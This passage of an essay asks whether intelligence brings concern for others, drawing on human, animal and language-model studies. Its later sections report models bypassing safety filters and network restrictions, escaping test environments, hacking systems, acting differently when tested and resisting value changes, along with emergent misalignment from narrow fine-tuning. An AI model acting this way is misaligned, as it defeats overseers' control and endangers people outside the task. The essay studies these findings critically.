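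He has a serious argument here for the weaker claim that concern will usually accompany intelligence in the machines people actually build. If the same training that makes a model capable also makes it decent, nobody has to add the decency separately. But the decency would come from the people whose writing the model learned from, and an equally capable system that had learned from something else might have none. Predicting what people would say about killing also requires only knowledge, which a paperclip maximiser fluent in English would have too.

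Heylighen is selective about which values models absorb from their training text. The people who wrote that text were products of natural selection, and they wrote about ambition, revenge and the fear of death as well as kindness. If models pick up the writers' values, there is no obvious reason they would pick up only the gentle ones. Absorbing conventional norms also doesn't reliably keep models from taking bad intermediate steps. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still resorted to hacking, which most of those writers would have condemned.

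He also argues that users select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems submissive rather than selfish. But he reports that chatbots eager to please have encouraged some users in paranoid or suicidal thinking. A friend who cared about these users would have disagreed with them. Selecting systems for pleasing people can produce behavior that looks like concern but fails when concern matters most.

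Heylighen's reassurance no longer applies if machines begin to reproduce for themselves. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, those best at spreading would multiply, and they might compete with us for electricity. Hendrycks thinks natural selection already acts on AI, through competition between companies and between armies. *The selfish machine*, an essay about his paper, describes the opposite assumption, that intelligence and survival are separate in AI, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals we choose. Under that assumption, machines will care about us only if our choices, deliberate or not, make them care. If Hendrycks is correct, selection may favour machines that care about their partners, but those partners may all be other machines within a few generations.

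## Whether more intelligent people and animals care more

If intelligence tends to produce concern for others, by whatever route, then cleverer people should be kinder on average, and members of cleverer species should help one another more. Rafizadeh's impression is that cleverer people are kinder. Such impressions are hard to trust, because people tend to assume that someone described as clever is also decent, as Myers and Everett's participants did with Tom. Studies that have given many thousands of people both intelligence tests and tests of how they read or treat others are a better guide.

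### Reading other people's feelings

Intelligent people are slightly better than others at telling what someone feels. Across more than a hundred samples, intelligence correlates at about 0.19 with skill at recognising emotions from faces, voices and gestures, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation of that size leaves about 96% of the differences between people in this skill unexplained. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also be the better reader of emotions about 56 times in 100.

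The advantage seems to extend to very high scorers. *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa* (Egeland, 2019) compared 63 members of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, with 101 other Norwegians. The members were better at recognising emotions overall, particularly anger.

Vocabulary may explain some of this, since telling contempt from disgust is easier if you know exactly what the words mean. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* found that scores on emotion tests correlated so closely with scores on vocabulary and general knowledge tests that the two couldn't be clearly separated in several analyses. The emotion test scores did not correlate with measures of how well people functioned socially and emotionally.

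These tests measure cognitive empathy, which a con artist needs as much as a nurse does. However, *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found that people with more psychopathic traits tended to have somewhat less cognitive empathy, with a correlation of about −0.23. The correlation with a tendency to manipulate others was only −0.09, so manipulative people understood others nearly as well as anyone else did.

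### Intelligence and callousness

Psychologists group three unpleasant traits as the Dark Triad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people, narcissism is a sense of superiority and entitlement, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite ideas. One was that clever people might have more of these traits, because they can exploit others and avoid the consequences. The other was that less clever people might have more of them, because they resort to manipulation when they can't succeed by respectable means.

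The data supported neither idea. Across 48 samples and 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, and none was statistically significant. But O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so they probably missed many of the most callous people.

*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included these groups. It covered 94 studies of psychopathy and several related disorders, with 46,784 people in total, and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) found nearly the same correlation, −0.08, among 34,253 people. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a chance, again assuming bell curves.

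| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Meta-analysis | Chance that the more intelligent of two people has more of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | 48% |
| Its emotional side (callousness, lack of remorse) | −0.16 | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | 45% |
| Its interpersonal side (charm, manipulation) | 0.14 | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | 54% |
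| Its impulsive and antisocial side | −0.09 | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | 47% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | Michels | 51% |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | Michels | 51% |

The emotional side of psychopathy is the closest of these to a lack of moral concern, and the evidence on it gives Rafizadeh some support. More intelligent people are a little less callous. They may also be a little more charming and manipulative, but that result was barely statistically significant, and Michels found no such link.

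The results behind these averages also vary widely between studies, and chance doesn't explain the variation. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.19 in samples of women but −0.03 in samples of men, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If intelligence itself made people less psychopathic, the correlation should be similar in both sexes.

Some results suggest a stronger link. Michels pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies and found a correlation of −0.32, although most of the studies showed only about −0.1 separately. Michels suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation, for instance if one study tested hardened offenders with little schooling and another tested ordinary volunteers. Michels puts more trust in the larger analysis. The website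 Clearer Thinking reports correlations of −0.24 for sadism and −0.20 for narcissism in its own sample of 701 people, and almost none for Machiavellianism.

Even the larger figures may partly reflect money and education. Intelligent people tend to stay longer at school and get better jobs, and someone with a secure income has less reason to cheat and more to give away. A low psychopathy score also isn't the same as kindness, because someone who has never felt the urge to hurt or deceive anyone may never have made an effort to help anyone either.

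### Cooperation in groups sorted by test score

Questionnaires can't show how people act when kindness means giving something up. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had students take an intelligence test and return two days later to play games for money. Without telling the students, the researchers divided them into higher and lower scorers and had them play only with others in their own group.

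The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, they got 48 points each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, and when a game ended, each player started a new one with someone else.

At first the two groups cooperated about equally often. By the end, the higher scorers cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the lower scorers about 40%. This difference is far larger than any in the personality research, and it appears to support the emergence claim.

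But the higher scorers don't seem to have cared more about their partners. When asked afterwards why they had cooperated, the two groups were about equally likely to agree that it was the right thing to do or that it made them feel nice. They differed mainly in how consistently they played. Lower scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them much more later. Proto and colleagues compare this to a laboratory task in which people can state a rule correctly and still forget to follow it. Higher scorers were at least as quick to punish a partner who defected. In a game where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the two groups did equally well.

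Proto and colleagues also ran the repeated dilemma with only a 50% chance of another round, which cut the average game from four rounds to two. Cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session of higher scorers. A shorter game ought not to have reduced players' concern for their partners. Suppose a player thinks her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. By cooperating in a single round, she gives up an average of 7.5 points (2 if the partner cooperates and 13 if not), and her partner gains an average of 30.5 (36 or 25). If she valued her partner's points at even a quarter of her own, she would cooperate however soon the game was likely to end. Most of the higher scorers apparently valued their partners' points less than this, unless they had become very pessimistic about whether their partners would cooperate.

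People who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated more at first, but the difference faded with experience. When Proto and colleagues mixed the more and less intelligent groups, the more intelligent players didn't take advantage of the others. Both groups cooperated more over time, and their earnings tended to converge.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players each other's intelligence scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In another game, where the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force the outcome they liked best. A superintelligence would know how its abilities compared with ours, as these players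 did with their partners.

### Which animals help one another

If intelligence produced concern, the cleverest species should be the most helpful, but experiments don't show this. Researchers usually give an animal the chance to help another at little sacrifice to itself. In experiments by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues, a rat that found its cagemate shut in a narrow tube learned to open the door and let it out. Rats also freed strangers, but only those of a strain they had lived with. Rats raised from birth with a different strain helped strangers of that strain and not of their own. Sceptics suspect that the rats wanted company more than they wanted to end another's distress, but even if so, whether a rat helped depended on whom it had lived with.

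Chimpanzees are much better than rats at solving problems, but they have done worse in some of these tests. Joan Silk and her colleagues let chimpanzees choose between getting food only for themselves and getting the same food plus some for a chimpanzee next door. The chimpanzees chose the generous option no more often when they had a neighbour than when the next enclosure was empty. In later experiments, chimpanzees often handed over an object that a person or another chimpanzee was struggling to reach, so they may help more readily when the other's aim is obvious and no food distracts them. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that bonobos, despite their gentler reputation, failed to help in two different kinds of test.

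Cleverness doesn't predict helpfulness among birds either. Azure-winged magpies and African grey parrots have helped others in tests, according to *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*. Ravens are good at solving puzzles but mostly haven't helped others in tests. In *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics*, young ravens seldom passed on useful tokens when they gained nothing by it.

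Among primates, the way a species raises its young is a better guide to its generosity than its intelligence is. Common marmosets are small South American monkeys that live in family groups in which every member helps to carry and feed the infants. A marmoset with food will hold it out, call the young over and wait for them to take it. In tests in captivity, marmosets may share up to 80% of the food they get, according to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, summarises results from lemurs, monkeys and apes showing that unprompted giving goes with care of infants by animals other than the mother, and is highest in humans and in the monkey family that includes marmosets. In 2014, she and her colleagues compared 15 primate species and found that shared infant care predicted unprompted giving far better than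 anything else they examined. A chimpanzee's brain is dozens of times heavier than a marmoset's, so brainpower is a poor explanation for the marmoset's generosity.

Giving also varies within a species. In Burkart's study of 49 marmosets, groups with more female helpers were less generous. She links this to breeding, since female helpers seem to have more mixed motives than males for looking after another's infant.

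Shared care isn't a perfect predictor of helpfulness either. Cottontop tamarins and meerkats share the care of their young, but both have failed tests of helpfulness. Some animals may help with the young to avoid punishment, because in some species the group attacks members that don't do their share. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* discusses the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's view that helpers in such species must still have some motive to help, whatever evolutionary pressure produced it.

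Humans fit the primate pattern. In other living apes, mothers provide almost all infant care, whereas in human societies people other than the mother provide, on average, about half of a child's care after early infancy. Our ancestors may have become unusually helpful because they raised children together. If so, it is partly a coincidence that humans are both intelligent and concerned for others.

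Octopuses evolved considerable intelligence without the kind of social life that seems to have made marmosets generous. They solve mazes, open jars and escape from tanks, but most species live alone, and some octopuses eat one another. A mother guards her eggs, often starving while she does so, and usually dies around the time they hatch, so she has no later family life in which concern for others would be useful. Few researchers have tested whether an octopus would help another, so we can't conclude that octopuses lack concern for others.

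### From brains to machines

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and kindness in humans would be weak evidence about machines. The people in these studies all have the same basic kind of brain, with whatever drives evolution built into it. If Byrnes is right about those drives, more intelligent people may be kinder because they are better at working out how to help people they already care about. A machine without those drives might become more intelligent without becoming kinder.

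Comparing species avoids only part of this problem. Rats, chimpanzees and humans all descend from early mammals that fed and protected their young, so they aren't independent tests of what intelligence does. If an ancestor passed on capacities for both learning and attachment, its descendants could have both without either having caused the other. The octopus is a more useful case because its line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, long before either had much of a brain, but it is only one case and is also an evolved animal.

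The evidence also covers a narrow range of intelligence. If the correlation of −0.16 between intelligence and callousness held all the way up the human scale, someone with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above the average, would be about half a standard deviation less callous than the average person. Nobody knows whether the same trend continues for a mind far more intelligent than any human. It might flatten or reverse, or concern might appear only at a level that no animal has reached. The weak results in humans therefore remove one of the reasons people give for believing the emergence claim, but they don't refute it for superintelligence.

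### Whether knowledge widened moral concern

A defender of the emergence claim can also point to changes in whole societies. Over the last three centuries, people have learned a great deal about the world, and many have come to think that slaves, foreigners, women and animals matter more than their ancestors supposed. Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because once we step on, we may have to go further than we meant to. Someone who defends his own interests to his neighbours has to offer reasons they can accept, and the same reasons may apply to people he has never met. On this view, a machine that reasoned far better than we do would extend its concern much further than we have.

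This explains some moral changes quite well. In the late 1780s, British opponents of the slave trade published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, showing rows of people packed side by side below deck. Many readers were appalled. But the captains and owners of slave ships had known these facts for years and had used them to plan their voyages. The diagram affected readers who already disliked cruelty and hadn't realised how much of it the trade involved.

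The growth of knowledge also coincided with other changes that could have widened moral concern. People became richer and safer, and those whom the law had excluded organised, went on strike and sometimes rebelled. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, won their freedom by fighting, without needing to persuade the planters. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because they happened together and there is only one history to study.

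Learning has often made people care less. About half of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. Knowledge of nutrition, breeding and disease let farmers keep billions of chickens indoors at very low cost. People now know far more about what a chicken can feel than they did in 1900, but they keep many more chickens in worse conditions.

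The reasoning that Singer compares to an escalator can only widen concern that already exists, and people started out caring about somebody. A parent who loves her own child can come to see that a stranger's child matters in the same way. A machine that began with a little concern for a few people might widen it by similar reasoning, perhaps much faster than we have. A machine that began with none would see no inconsistency in being indifferent to both children.

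## Whether AI models have acquired concern, and whether it grows with capability

Language models may already have some of the concern that such a machine would lack, because they learn from people. Developers build them in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous amount of human writing. If a boy in a story finds a shivering dog on the doorstep, most writers will have him bring it indoors, so a model that predicts stories well has to predict this. Over billions of passages, it learns how considerate people behave, as well as how bullies and swindlers do.

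Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. People, or other models applying written principles, compare possible answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred ones more likely. A user who writes that her father has died will probably get a kind reply, partly because the judges preferred kind replies. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, post-training aimed to make the model behave in line with the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

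A model built this way might want people to fare well, or it might only have learned which replies people like. Its condolences would read the same either way. Its behavior when helping someone conflicts with another goal is more informative.

Even if the most capable models turned out to be the kindest, their intelligence might not be the reason. Children become taller and more polite between the ages of three and ten, but height doesn't make them polite. Their parents teach them manners during those years. Similarly, larger models usually learn from more human text, and developers have had more practice at post-training by the time they make later models. Either difference could make the models kinder.

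A comparison between two versions of Opus 5 partly separates capability from training. Anthropic made a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards and tested whether each version could run a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version was far from able to run one by itself, and the finished model refused to take part. Both presumably knew much the same about propaganda and its victims, so the refusal probably came from the finished model's extra training.

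### Reading feelings and ranking outcomes

Language models overtook people on some tests of emotional understanding several years ago. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, all now old, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56% in the original validation studies. These tests measure cognitive empathy, the ability to understand feelings. If that were enough to produce concern, the models should have had plenty of it, but Williams and Rosman found models much weaker on affective empathy.

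Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what models want. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Then they gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the formula

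P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the difference in value into a probability. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. These models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

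Preferences can become more coherent without becoming kinder. Gibbard's Caligula, who is coherent but cruel, would have done well on these tests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

The ten-to-one ratio is less solid than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues inferred it from fitted curves instead of asking GPT-4o directly how many Americans it would sacrifice. They fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the value of N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same value as a given number in another. If two countries' curves have the same slope, a, one life in the first country is worth two in the second when their values of b differ by 0.7a, and ten when they differ by 2.3a. A moderate gap between the curves can therefore produce a large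 ratio. The curve also implies that saving two lives instead of one matters as much as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000, which few people would accept as a description of their concern for others.

The order in which options are listed can also affect a model's choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how far four small models favoured an option because of its position in the list, with 0 meaning no bias. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, the figure for one Llama model rose from 0.172 to 2.628, and the figure for a Qwen model went from 0.305 to −1.141, so it now favoured the opposite position. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders to cancel such biases, but this also makes a model that always picks the first option look as if it had weighed the options and found them equal. Their most coherent results came from much larger models,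 which may be less affected by order.

Two of their findings bear on whether concern grows with capability. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion. We would expect this if the emergence claim were true, but we would also expect it because most human writing condemns coercion and companies train their models to avoid it. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed. Bostrom's argument about protecting one's goals would lead us to expect this whether or not those values were kind.

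The larger models' preferences also became more alike, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text, though we would also see it if intelligence led every mind towards the same values.

### Whether more reasoning brings more giving

Since about 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before they answer. This makes them much better at mathematics and planning. If thinking harder led to concern for others, these models should also be more generous.

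*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with a public goods game. Four players each had 100 points, which they could keep or put into a shared fund. The fund doubled whatever it received and divided it equally among the four. A player who contributed her 100 points therefore lost 50, and the other three gained 50 each. Contributing was worthwhile for anyone who valued a point for another player at more than a third of a point for herself.

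GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut its contributions by 58%.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. They added a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which one player decides how many of 100 points to give another.

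| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

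The reasoning models were less generous in every case, but the size of the change varied widely. Claude hardly changed in the first two games, and DeepSeek V3 had seldom cooperated in the first place.

Li and Shirado suggest that the original generosity came from post-training, in which people rewarded helpful answers. They trace the greed to reasoning methods that researchers first developed to win at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The link with poker is speculative, but if both explanations are right, neither the generosity nor the greed came from intelligence itself.

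The models may also have misunderstood what the researchers wanted. In one trial, GPT-4o broke the problem into five steps, the last of which included making sure of its own self-interest, though nobody had told it to be selfish. Textbooks that discuss these games usually assume that players want as many points as possible, so a model that thinks carefully about the game may conclude that this is how to play it. People who play a board game to win can still care about their opponents. The points are also worthless to a model outside the game, and its partner may not exist.

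A longer experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) produced a similar contrast. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round, and the shared fund multiplied contributions by 1.6. The players could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices that contributed 5 or less |
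|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% |

People contributed 18.3 tokens on average in an earlier version of the game. The ordinary models did better overall than the reasoning models, but o3-mini gave more on average at higher reasoning settings. This tests the effect of reasoning better than comparing two different models, because the same model reasons for longer. However, the result for the high setting comes from only one run, in which nearly a third of the choices were close to purely selfish.

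Llama, the model that gave most, may not have done so out of concern. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote its explanation that contributing all 20 tokens would increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". If all seven players are in one group, a contribution of 20 tokens returns only 20 × 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 4.6, to the contributor. Llama also hoped that the others would reward it, but it would need at least 15 tokens in rewards to avoid a loss. Its generosity rested partly on bad arithmetic, so better reasoning might end it, as it might with Millidge's agent.

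### Newer models in the same games

More recent experiments don't show a general decline in cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models were first told whether the partner had a cooperative or competitive reputation. The partner then followed either a generous strategy, which always rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. After each round, the models were shown a picture of the partner's face.

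The three older models, which didn't use extended reasoning, cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation or played generously. Faces mattered less, but cooperation was still about 11 percentage points higher with a partner who looked pleased when both sides cooperated and regretful after exploiting the model than with one who showed the opposite feelings. This shows that the models used faces to judge a partner's intentions, but not that they cared whether the partner was happy.

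De Melo and colleagues also gave the models a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, so even a selfish player should always cooperate. The older models didn't do so reliably, which suggests that they hadn't fully understood the payoffs and that their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma wasn't a deliberate sacrifice. Three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, almost always cooperated in the harmony game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they based their choices mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation. Some kept cooperating to the end, while others defected in the last round. The researchers point out that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training, so the changes may not be due to reasoning.

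In the largest of these studies, a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were fairly similar in how well they coordinated with partners and thought ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

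Cooperation also changed in opposite directions across successive models from OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so a general increase in capability can't explain the opposite trends.

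Affonso also found some evidence for the emergence claim. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger models about 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano or GPT-5 Mini. Larger models may become more cooperative when a developer's methods stay roughly the same.

But the larger and smaller models mostly played against different opponents. Affonso tested nine leading models only against fixed strategies, once in each combination, whereas the 16 others also played against one another. Many of the models copied their opponents' moves, so their average cooperation rates depended heavily on whom they played. Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. Some of the apparent gain from size could therefore be due to the difference in opponents.

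Affonso thinks a model's behavior in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, shows why it cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, as a selfish player might. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, whereas people usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in that round. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may value cooperation for its own sake.

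This is the best sign of concern in any of the games, but there are other explanations. Affonso accepts that the models may not tend to reason backwards from the last round. A model that had learned the rule "return a favour" would also cooperate in the tenth round if its partner had cooperated in the ninth. And a disposition to care about others should show up in other games. Affonso reports that Anthropic's models made fair offers when dividing money, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. But Affonso also reports that models which cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't generally demand less in bargaining.

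Reading much into any single cooperation rate is risky, because the same model can score very differently in different studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma and 8.3% of the time in Affonso's tests. In de Melo and colleagues' version, its average was somewhere between 43% and 57%. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner, while Affonso labelled the options with random letters, and the number of rounds also differed. We would hesitate to call a person generous or ruthless if her behaviour varied this much between games.

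### How easily training and prompting change a model's conduct

If a model's considerate behaviour followed from what it understands, it should be hard to change without changing that understanding. Some experiments suggest it is quite easy to change. Betley and colleagues found that further training on computer code with security holes could make a model behave badly in general. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model gave harmful answers to open questions about power, harm and society, which had nothing to do with code. It could still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so the training hadn't just switched off its safeguards.

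Other researchers have produced this "emergent misalignment" in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. In some cases, a tiny addition that altered the model's internal activity along a single direction was enough to cause it.

A model trained to give bad medical advice presumably still knows that the advice could hurt someone. That knowledge didn't stop it from learning to give the advice, which counts against the idea that understanding people's interests is enough to make a system protect them. But the training actively rewarded bad conduct, and people can also become callous under that sort of pressure.

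The damage may spread because, in human writing, someone who gives reckless medical advice is likely to be careless of people in other ways, and the model has learned that these traits go together. The effects of training a model in one kind of consideration might then spread just as widely. That would help developers who want to build concern in, but the link between the traits would come from human writing.

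The effect is also uneven, with some questions bringing out much worse answers than others (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which questions these would be from the model's internal activity as it processed each one before the narrow training. This worked even with activity from the pre-trained model, so some of the weak points seem to date from when the model was only learning to predict text. The researchers also tried different training schedules but didn't find a good way for the model to learn the narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere.

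Researchers can change a model's generosity while it is running. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to altruism. When researchers subtracted from the activity along this direction, the model wrote about maximising its payoff when it divided money with another player, and used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer on average. When they added the same amount instead, the model almost never used that word and wrote about making a difference to the other person. It used the word "kind" 1.1 times per answer, compared with 0.02 times when the activity was left unchanged.

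Such a dial suggests that a model can become more or less altruistic without changing in other ways. The dial resembles the selfishness parameter in the empathic learner described earlier, except that training produced it and researchers found it afterwards. If the model also turned out to reason worse at one end of the dial, Railton's suggestion that moral and other abilities depend on each other would look more plausible.

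Models also share some human quirks. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports an experiment in which models divided sums of 5 to 15 dollars between themselves and someone who had no say in the split. Reasoning models gave more away when the researchers had induced sadness in them, as people tend to do. Models without extended reasoning were less consistent. A system that had learned how sad people behave would naturally show this effect, while there is no obvious reason why skill at planning would produce it.

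### Conduct outside the games

Real work is a better test than a game because it can affect other people. Anthropic monitors how its models are used inside the company and runs an automated audit in which other models try to draw out bad behaviour. Opus 5 got the best overall results of any Anthropic model in the audit and cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. But it isn't Anthropic's most capable model. The company rates it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which is closely related to the more restricted Mythos 5. In an earlier system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable in behaviour to the older Opus 4.8, though it was considerably better at exploiting weaknesses in software.

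Among Anthropic's models, a more powerful model wasn't clearly better behaved than its predecessor, and the best-behaved model was a later one that was weaker in some respects. Better post-training would explain this more easily than greater intelligence would. Anthropic both trained the models and wrote the tests, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about the scores.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives three more specific reasons for caution. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. A model may behave better because it recognises it is being tested, and the essay argues that Anthropic underestimates how often this happens. The evaluators are largely models from the same family, so they may share the assumptions of the model they are judging. The essay acknowledges that none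 of this means Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Better behaviour doesn't necessarily mean lower risk, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it behaves badly. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the Opus 5 system card, quotes Anthropic's judgement that the risk from misaligned behaviour is "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

While monitoring Opus 5, Anthropic caught it trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and wasn't pursuing a goal of its own.

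An employee who props open a fire door to bring in a delivery is thinking about the delivery and doesn't want anyone to burn. Opus 5's conduct may have been similar, since network restrictions protect people the model never encounters. But caring about people includes considering those who are out of sight, and a model that attended only to the person instructing it would endanger other people while helping its user.

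In more serious cases, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. A model might have done this because it didn't care who was harmed. It might also have mistaken a real computer for part of the exercise, in which case it could have cared a great deal and still done it. Goertzel thinks the models were only trying to complete their goals, which suggests they were pursuing success in the task itself.

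A model that breaks into systems to raise its score can also lack concern for their owners, just as a burglar who wants only the money doesn't care enough about the householder to leave it. The important question is whether the model had evidence that the systems were real and belonged to somebody, but carried on anyway. Even without such evidence, someone who was concerned about others would have tried to find out before breaking in. These models could break into computer systems, so they could probably also have checked who owned them.

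A related problem is obedience, since post-training rewards models for doing what users ask. Affonso cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with dishonest requests 79 to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people acting as agents. Unless post-training also teaches models to consider everyone else, a very capable assistant may be very good at helping users harm others. Opus 5's low score for cooperating with misuse suggests that developers can reduce this tendency.

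### What a cleaner test would look like

To find out whether intelligence itself produces concern, researchers would have to vary intelligence and human moral influence separately. Ideally, they would train a series of systems, from weak to very capable, without any human moral content. Each system would work at a task in a world with other beings. It could learn what harmed or helped them, but its training would never reward it for helping. The researchers would then see whether it gave up some success at its task to spare the other beings harm.

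| Comparison | If intelligence produces concern | If human data and training produce it |
|---|---|---|
| More capable systems against less capable ones, with the same moral content | More capable systems help more | Little difference |
| More moral content against less, at the same capability | Little difference | More moral content leads to more help |
| A very capable system with no human moral content | It helps | It doesn't help |

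Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game was a small-scale version of the last comparison, and its selfish agents rarely helped. But those agents were far from generally intelligent, so someone who believes the emergence claim can reasonably ask for a test with a more capable system.

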